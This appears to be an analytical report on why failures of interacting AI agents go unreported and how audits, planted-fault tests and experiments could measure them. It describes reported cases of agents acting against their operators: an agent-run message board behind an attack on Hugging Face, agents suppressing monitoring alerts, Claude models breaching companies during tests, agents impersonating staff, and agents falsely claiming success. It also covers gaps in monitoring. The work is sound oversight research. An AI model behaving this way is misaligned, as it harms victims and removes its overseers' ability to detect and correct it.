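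Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, keeps a list of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The true figure is probably higher, because the list can't include incidents that are still secret.

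The length of the delay also depends on which event it is counted from. OpenAI's delay in the Hugging Face incident was 70 days counted from the first note on 12 May, but ten days counted from the breach on 11 July. Failures that build up between agents may have no obvious first action to count from.

Only 24% of the incidents on Manifold's list, about 14 of the 59, came with a full explanation of the root cause. Readers of the other 45 or so reports may be unable to tell whether another agent contributed. Even OpenAI's unusually detailed report omits the instructions the company gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

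### Failures that set off no alarm

Some multi-agent failures would be hard to notice even with complete records and attentive staff, because nothing in any one agent's trace looks wrong. In the compensation simulation, the breach of the cap appears only when someone adds up the payments. A company can monitor totals such as compensation per customer, but only those it knows are important.

Even when results are added up, ordinary variation can hide a small effect. Suppose purchasing agents from different companies gradually develop a habit that raises contract prices by 2%, while prices for similar contracts normally vary by about 10% (one standard deviation). No single contract would look suspicious. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 390 contracts negotiated between agents and another 390 negotiated some other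 way. A company that signs 100 of each a year would need almost four years of data.

The analyst would also need a *baseline*, a record of what happens without the interaction. The German petrol study had one, but if every company in an industry switches to purchasing agents within a few months, no comparison group remains. Comparing prices before and after the switch would be less reliable because costs and demand also change over that period.

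A failure can also go unnoticed if the baseline shifts with it. For example, a company might set an alert for when prices rise more than 2% above the previous month's. If interaction between agents pushes prices up by 0.5% a month, the alert never goes off, even though prices rise 12.7% over two years.

Anyone tracking only the overall rate of unauthorised messages in OpenAI's training run would have missed the rise in the more serious kind. OpenAI discovered that rise only after the attack, when it reviewed the agents' reasoning.

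None of this is evidence that slow, hidden failures are common among language-model agents. But because a hidden failure looks the same as no failure, the absence of reports is very weak evidence against failures of this kind. It is stronger evidence against failures that stop a service or empty an account.

### Forms that assume one system and one cause

Even when someone notices the harm, incident reports can also leave out the interaction between agents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the European Commission's draft guidelines for this duty assume one system, one occurrence and a simple chain from cause to harm. The draft also gives users, researchers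 and civil society groups no structured way to report incidents themselves.

In the case of the eight agents that overloaded a shared data service, someone filling in a form about one system would have to pick one agent and explain what it did wrong. That agent had made a permitted number of requests and retried when the service refused them, so the person might truthfully answer "nothing", or might blame the data service. Either way, anyone who later searched the reports for failures between agents would not find this one.

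A field on the report form for other systems involved would help more when one company runs all the agents than when the agents have different owners. Two companies could file separate reports that nobody connects, or both might file nothing because each company's own part looked harmless.

Two cases are a good argument for letting outsiders report failures. Petrol stations had no reason to report that their margins had gone up, and economists found the pattern. A research lab made the attempts on the Canadian archive public.

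The examples from Fernández Ashman and colleagues don't all support their case equally well. They mention a Russian network that fed propaganda to several AI models, which then repeated it. Each model could have repeated it on its own, so the number of models increased the harm but didn't necessarily make it a multi-agent failure. They also cite a cyberattack in which a person broke the work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. This attack shows that harm can build up over many small steps, but a person had planned all of it.

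The guidelines were due to take effect in August 2026, but an EU law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Article 73 concerns incidents with these systems, so it may produce few reports before those dates. The criticism also applies to a draft from before January 2026, and the final wording may resolve some of it.

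### Why a company might stay silent

Without an effective duty to report, a company's decision to disclose a failure depends largely on what it expects to gain or lose. OpenAI's experience after July suggests that openness can bring legal and political scrutiny. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

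California's lawsuit also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. The state cites an October report in which the company revealed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

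But the state also objects to OpenAI's secrecy. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major AI laboratory has found.

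Those 80 incidents give a rare indication of how often failures are reported. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article that relays NBC News, says OpenAI made 27 of them public, which is at most about a third. If the same rate held for multi-agent failures, there would be roughly three recognised cases for every published one. The eight known incidents would then represent about 24 recognised cases, and the total could reach thousands only if most failures went unrecognised.

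This estimate is unreliable, partly because its figures come from one side of a lawsuit and concern one company's laboratory tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported the 80 cases itself, that they are not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny by then, which probably led it to find and publish more incidents. An ordinary business whose AI purchasing agent malfunctions does not face that pressure.

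Employees may hesitate to report failures that their company won't disclose. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they claim that the company punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, and they warn of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may now be less willing to discuss an incident with outsiders.

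Outside investigators also have some reason to soften their reports, because they usually need an invitation to investigate the next incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about discouraging future invitations affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, since a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by keeping investigators out.

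Insurance might have given companies a reason to document their losses, since a business has to explain a loss to claim for it. But Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that several insurers, including AIG, want to exclude AI-related liabilities that arise from systemic risks. If interaction between agents counts as such a risk, companies would not file claims for the losses it causes.

### Would a large failure stay hidden?

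Large failures usually have victims, and victims complain, which is the best reason to doubt that much is missing from the record. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The client that found kitchen mixers among its car accessories phoned the engineers, and traders noticed the flash crash within minutes. In each case, the failure would have come to light even if the people running the software had been dishonest or inattentive.

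Some victims even report attempts that do little harm. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from another company's tests probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data. If targets publish cases this minor, a serious attack on a well-run organisation is unlikely to stay secret for long. However, Epoch AI is an AI research organisation, so it was more likely than most to recognise what was happening and to think it worth publishing.

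This argument works well for sudden harm that the victim can see, but not when many people each lose a little. In the earlier petrol example, a driver paid about €1.60 more to fill a tank. If a million drivers paid that much extra every week, they would lose about €83 million a year, yet hardly any of them would notice. The argument is also weak when the loss falls on the company that runs the agents, since the company can absorb it without telling anyone.

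A victim may also recognise the harm without knowing that interaction between agents caused it. Hugging Face could see that AI agents had attacked it, but the message board was on OpenAI's systems. Without OpenAI's cooperation, the public record might include a cyberattack by unknown agents but not how they had organised it.

Most of the failures missing from the record are therefore probably small individually, though some may be large in total. Small failures can still matter later. The note of 12 May only requested a missing file, and it had no victim who could have complained. But the message board that grew from it was still in use while OpenAI trained the model that drove the attack in July.

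## How can the explanations be told apart?

The expected number of published multi-agent failures is the product of four quantities:

*expected reports = exposure × failure rate × detection rate × reporting rate*

A low count means at least one of the four factors is small, but it doesn't show which. The table gives three imaginary situations that each lead to ten reports a year. It measures exposure as the number of systems with interacting agents, and combines the last two rates into the share of failures that become public.

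| Situation | Systems | Share that fail | Failures | Share made public | Reports | Expected failures in 1,000 randomly chosen systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interaction | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Few failures | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Most failures hidden | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 |

A more complete catalogue of public incidents wouldn't help tell the explanations apart, since all three situations produce the same ten entries. Aviation has the same problem. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA collects voluntary safety reports and merges duplicates, but warns that the reports can't show how often incidents happen overall.

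The last column shows what an auditor could expect to find in 1,000 random systems. If the auditor took four or more failures as a sign of the 1% rate, and three or fewer as a sign of the 0.1% rate, they would be right at least 98% of the time. A sample of 100 systems is too small, because even at the 1% rate it would contain no failures 37% of the time.

The audit can't separate the first situation from the third. Telling them apart requires a census of systems in which agents can affect one another, which would count 10,000 in the first situation and 100,000 in the third. The census has to include links that nobody planned, because if it found only a tenth of the systems in the third situation, it would also count 10,000.

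With both measurements, researchers can estimate the share of failures made public by dividing the number of public reports by the estimated number of failures. In the third situation, ten failures in the 1,000 audited systems imply about 1,000 among all 100,000, so the ten public reports cover about 1% of them. Allowing for chance in the audit, the share could be between 0.5% and 2%, still far below 10%.

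The auditor can separate detection from reporting by asking whether the owner already knew about each failure. If owners had recorded four of the ten, the detection rate would be about 40% and the reporting rate about 2.5%. With only ten failures, though, the detection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

### What a random audit has to assume

An audit that finds no failures still sets an upper bound on the failure rate. If a share p of systems fail, the chance that n independent systems are all free of failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n. For 1,000 systems, the bound is 0.3%. If the audit catches only a share s of the failures in the systems it examines, the bound rises to 3/(ns), which is 0.6% for 1,000 systems when s is one half.

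The systems must be a random sample, but companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than most. The systems must also fail independently. If the 1,000 systems came from 20 vendors, and each vendor's systems shared the same flaws, the audit would amount to 20 observations and the bound would be about 14%.

The auditor also has to choose n in advance, because someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will too often stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run shows a type of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop, so n need not be fixed in advance.

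Their method builds on an older estimate, which divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. Ten such types in 5,000 runs would suggest a 0.2% chance that the next run shows a new type. On 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, the new method gave tighter bounds than versions of the older estimate. It can also use automated labels for some runs. But someone must still be able to recognise a failure, so the method doesn't cover failures that look like normal operation.

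The closest published example of a large audit of real use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to grade about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They aimed to detect any new kind of misaligned behaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 conversations with no instance of the behaviour. They found one known misbehaviour, which they call "calculator hacking", 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations.

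That shows an audit can measure quite rare behaviour, but this one reveals little about interacting agents. Its sample left out business accounts, coding tools and software that calls the models directly, where most interaction between agents probably happens.

A large sample can also measure the wrong quantity. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real coding sessions, but counts a problem only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. The result is the failure rate multiplied by the developers' detection rate. Adding more sessions would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the two rates.

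### Searching traces that already exist

A search of old traces is easier to arrange than a random audit because the owner already has the records. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to figures that Willison (2026) quotes, the company found the breaches in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 4.3 per 100,000 runs.

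Anthropic found the three incidents quickly once it had a reason to look. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the company suspended its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April. In one run, the model had concluded that it was inside a real company's system and stopped, so part of the evidence had already been stated explicitly.

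These agents worked alone, so the result doesn't measure how often multi-agent systems fail. It does suggest that a low detection rate can hide serious incidents even at a company that keeps good records. But three cases are too few to estimate that rate, because a company that normally noticed half of such breaches would still miss three in a row one time in eight.

A search like this also finds mostly what the searcher is looking for. Anthropic was looking for agents that had reached real systems, so its search could easily miss two agents that had talked each other into a bad purchase.

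### How many planted faults does a detector find?

Researchers need to measure s, the share of failures that an audit catches. One way is to give the auditor traces with known failures. Ma and colleagues did this with 100 traces from their simulated offices. Of these traces, 44 contained the failure that the scenario was meant to test. Four AI auditors with the same detailed instructions caught 44, 44, 41 and 18 of those failures.

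The upper bound therefore depends heavily on the choice of auditor. If an audit of 1,000 systems found nothing, the bound would be about 0.3% with the best of these auditors and 0.7% with the worst. Even an auditor that caught all 44 test cases could still have a true detection rate of 93%.

The two auditors with perfect scores also reported problems in 33 and 28 of the 56 other traces. The auditors were free to report anything, so some of these may be real failures that nobody had planted. A person would have to check, which is much easier when the auditor is told to cite the steps that support each finding. When one model was given that instruction, 80 of its 81 findings pointed to steps that existed. When it was simply asked for a written report, it still caught 43 of the 44 known failures, but only 42 of its 87 findings had usable citations.

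A detector that always raises an alarm would get a perfect score on a test that counts only the planted faults it catches. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports a test of a document-processing system on 120 synthetic companies, 100 of which had both a clean run and a run with planted errors. One monitor produced about 46 findings on every run, with or without planted errors, and accounted for about 96% of all findings in the test. It had detected a real defect, because the software treated every document as an invoice. But its findings were useless for telling which runs contained planted errors, and only the clean runs made this obvious.

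Planted faults also overstate detection if they are easier to spot than real ones, and researchers can plant only failures they have thought of. Testing detection on confirmed real cases is a useful supplement. Wijk and colleagues found that their automated search for tampered transcripts missed several cases they already knew about, including the agent that started the message board, so they treat the search's count as a minimum.

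### Two detectors and the failures that both miss

The overlap between two independent detectors' findings gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first detector caught 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all failures, the total is about 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different failures, so both detectors missed about 42.

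Biologists count animals this way by tagging one sample and seeing how many tagged animals appear in the next. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that the method is also used to estimate the number of faults in large programs. The simple formula assumes that every item is equally likely to be caught, which is doubtful for failures among agents because a stalled job is much easier to find than a contract that costs 2% too much.

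If both detectors miss the same kind of failure, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 200 failures, half of which stop a service while the other half raise costs without stopping anything. Both detectors look only for stopped services. One finds 40 failures and the other finds 30, including 12 found by both. The formula still gives 100, because neither detector can find the failures that only raise costs.

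Any contact between the detectors has a similar effect. If the second team reads the first team's list before it starts and the overlap rises to 20, the estimate falls to 60. Detectors that specialise in different failures overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. An overlap of four would give 300. Software that adds up payments and people who read randomly chosen traces would make a good pair, because they use different evidence but can cover the same failures.

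Small samples may give no estimate. *Context Engineering* (2026) applied the formula to problems in AI-assisted work, but the two lists did not overlap, so the formula required dividing by zero. Companies may also be willing to share totals but not individual cases, which leaves the overlap unknown. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a method for that situation, though results should be more precise when the overlap is known.

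The overlap between public incident catalogues doesn't show how many failures happened. Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidate entries through 17 kinds of sources and merged 115 duplicates, but they reject using these duplicates to estimate a total, because the sources overlap and aren't random samples. Every catalogue also misses the failures that companies keep secret, so even a perfect calculation would give only the number of public failures.

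Wijk and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They checked how complete their transcripts were only for agents that used the main message board. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, although the investigators believe this was a small part of the communication.

### Running the same work with and without interaction

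An audit can show how often systems fail, but finding out whether interaction is responsible usually takes an experiment. The basic experiment is to run the same jobs with the agents isolated and with them connected. If 2% of isolated runs and 10% of connected runs fail, interaction adds about eight percentage points to the failure rate. About 135 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Having the same chance of telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take about 23,500 runs of each kind, so experiments suit common failures much better than rare ones.

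*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a related design in 15 scenarios. It keeps the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed, and changes things such as who can communicate with whom, who appears to have authority, which agents are in the group and what incentives they have. It then uses a fixed test outside the agents to identify failures, and reports recurring failures across the scenarios. Changing who can communicate with whom gives good evidence about interaction, but changing incentives gives weaker evidence because a new incentive could also change what an agent does alone.

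Replacing some agents with scripts can show what kind of interaction a failure depends on. One type of script replays the messages from an earlier run, whatever the other agents do. If the failure still occurs, it didn't depend on the replaced agent's reactions. Another type reacts by a simple rule, which tests whether the failure requires a sophisticated agent. The Amazon spiral required both sellers to react, but a person with a calculator could have replaced one program by multiplying the rival's price by 1.27.

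Ma and colleagues used the same model to play the customer and other outside participants while varying the model under test. This makes the tested models easier to compare, though the model playing the customer can still respond differently from run to run.

To test whether simple settings prevent failures, researchers can vary the number of agents, the strength of the coupling and the length of the task one at a time. Each should leave a different pattern:

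- *Number of agents*: failures of a shared limit should jump once the agents' combined use can exceed it. For general reasoning mistakes there may be no such jump, as in the debate experiments by Pitre and colleagues.
- *Coupling*: a loop can change abruptly from harmless to harmful, as the booksellers' loop does when the product of their multipliers passes 1.
- *Length*: with a constant 1% risk per round, about 10% of tasks fail within ten rounds and 63% within 100. A faster increase would suggest that each mistake makes the next one more likely.

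Reid and colleagues recommend that companies expand their use of agents in stages. A company that does so could gather similar evidence by recording failures at each stage and raising the step limit for a random half of its systems first. It would then learn whether the limit had been preventing failures.

Failure rates measured in experiments must still predict rates in real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed the later part, and had a new model write the next reply. In 60 comparisons, their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed. The worst prediction was 21 times too low. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Those differences would probably matter more with several connected agents, since each agent is part of the others' environment.

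### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for the small number of reports predict different patterns:

| Evidence | Agents seldom interact | Settings are too simple | Failures go unnoticed | Failures go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Few systems with linked agents | Many linked systems, few failures | Failures that owners didn't know about | Failures already in owners' files |
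| Searches of old traces | Little contact between agents | Much contact, little harm | Many new cases | Few cases new to the owner |
| Delay before discovery | Usually short | Usually short | Long | Short, then a long wait before publication |
| Who discovers failures | Mostly the owner | Mostly the owner | Victims, researchers or later reviewers | Staff, with the public learning from leaks or lawsuits |
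| Reports as use grows | Rise with the number of linked systems | Stay low until companies loosen limits | Jump when monitoring improves | Jump when disclosure rules change |

These are tendencies, and several explanations can be true at once. The first two make the same predictions about delays and about who discovers the failures, so only evidence about how much agents interact can tell them apart. A rise in reports is also ambiguous unless someone tracks the number of linked systems and any changes in monitoring over the same period.

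The evidence on language-model agents fills only part of the table, and it differs between laboratories and ordinary use:

| Evidence | Laboratory training and testing | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | **Empty** for interacting agents | **Empty** for interacting agents; OpenAI has audited chats |
| Searches of old traces | Anthropic found three unknown breaches by agents acting alone; OpenAI found that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May | **Empty** |
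| Delay before discovery | 69 days from the first note at OpenAI until it linked its agents to the attack | Minutes to hours for a few stalled or runaway jobs; **empty** for slow failures |
| Who discovers failures | Hugging Face noticed the attack first; OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search | Engineers and a client, in a handful of cases |
| Reports as use grows | **Empty** | **Empty** |

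The laboratory evidence fits low detection best. The breached organisations weren't much better at detection than the laboratories, since two of Anthropic's three victims hadn't noticed the breach, according to The State of AI. OpenAI's case doesn't fit neatly under one explanation, because its staff saw some of the warning signs but failed to act on them.

The rows on delays and discoverers are biased because they can include only failures that someone discovered. A failure that has run unnoticed for a year adds nothing to the average delay. The quick discoveries in ordinary use therefore show that some failures are easy to notice, but not that most are.

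Kumar and colleagues' catalogue can't be used to fill the last row, even though it covers several years. Its yearly totals depend heavily on the mix of attacks, accidents and researchers' demonstrations that people chose to publish. The catalogue also doesn't count deployed systems, so the totals can't be converted into failure rates.

### Complex settings may hide their own failures

All of these measurements are harder to interpret if complex settings make failures more common and harder to detect. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It tested single agents on tasks with added hazards, first one at a time and then together. Collateral damage rose from 1.5% to 20.0% of runs, and false claims of success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. A supervisor who relied on the agents' own reports would have had the least reliable information in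 the conditions where the agents did the most damage.

The two effects can cancel out in a count of known failures. If supervisors noticed 65% of the damage at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one, they would know of about one case per 100 runs in both settings. Complex systems would then look no more dangerous than simple ones.

An average detection rate can hide this problem. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 systems, 9 of the 9,000 simple ones fail, as do 100 of the 1,000 complex ones. Detectors catch 90% of the failures in the simple systems and 5% in the complex ones, or about 13 in total. If testers planted faults evenly across all 10,000 systems, they would measure an average detection rate of 81.5%. Dividing the 13 known failures by that rate gives an estimate of 16, when the true number is 109.

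Auditors can correct for this by planting faults in simple and complex systems separately and adjusting each group's count by that group's detection rate. In this example, that gives roughly the right total, although a count of five is too small to give a precise estimate. Auditors should also sample more heavily from complex systems, where most of the uncertainty lies.

It also helps to judge results by evidence other than the agents' own accounts. The hazard study checked the final state of the databases and a log of the agents' actions, and it recorded failures even in runs that passed the ordinary test. Payment records would likewise show whether agents had exceeded a compensation cap, even if their summaries reported no problems. This approach works less well when nobody can say what the right final state would have been, as in a negotiation.

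Monitoring gaps can be concentrated where agents interact. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls to subagents. Testing the monitoring with faults planted in the main agent's trace would not have revealed this gap. The same work cites OpenAI's statement that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic, yet OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. High coverage is therefore little reassurance unless the unmonitored traffic resembles the rest.

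### Do private traces make audits impracticable?

Many companies would refuse to give an outsider their agents' traces, which can contain customers' data, trade secrets and passwords. Without these traces, the most important cells in the evidence table could stay empty no matter how good the statistical methods are.

The owner could do the audit and publish only rates. Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying information beforehand and reporting only totals and comparisons. Outsiders then have to trust the owner's choice of sample and grader. The study also excluded business customers, which shows how an audit that respects privacy can leave out the systems that matter here. An independent auditor could reduce the need for trust by choosing the sample and planting faults that the owner doesn't know about.

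Public data can sometimes replace private logs. Williams and colleagues found that predictions from a public collection of chats were weaker but still informative, and Li and colleagues used real coding sessions from a research dataset. A similar collection of traces from interacting business agents would help, but the companies willing to contribute to it might not be typical.

Outsiders can also work inside the company, so that the traces never leave it. METR's finding about subagent calls came from a pilot of this kind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that such assessors should also test whether agents can bypass monitoring of their own activity. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was similar and gives a rough idea of the cost. Wijk and colleagues used model access worth about $300 per transcript. Those transcripts were unusually long, and ordinary ones should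 cost much less. Still, an audit of 1,000 systems would be expensive for anyone except a large company or a government.

Some audits don't need full traces. An auditor can find out how often service agents break a shared cap using only the cap and the payment totals for each customer. The auditor then needs traces only for the systems where breaches occurred, to establish whether interaction caused them.

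How easy an audit is to carry out also depends on who controls the agents. It is easiest when one organisation controls them all, because that organisation can grant access to everything. On a shared platform, the operator could make random audits a condition of entry and appoint one auditor to see both sides of an exchange. On the open internet, nobody has a list of agents to sample from or the power to demand their records. Researchers could send out their own agents and record what happens to them, but they would miss most of what other people's agents do to one another.
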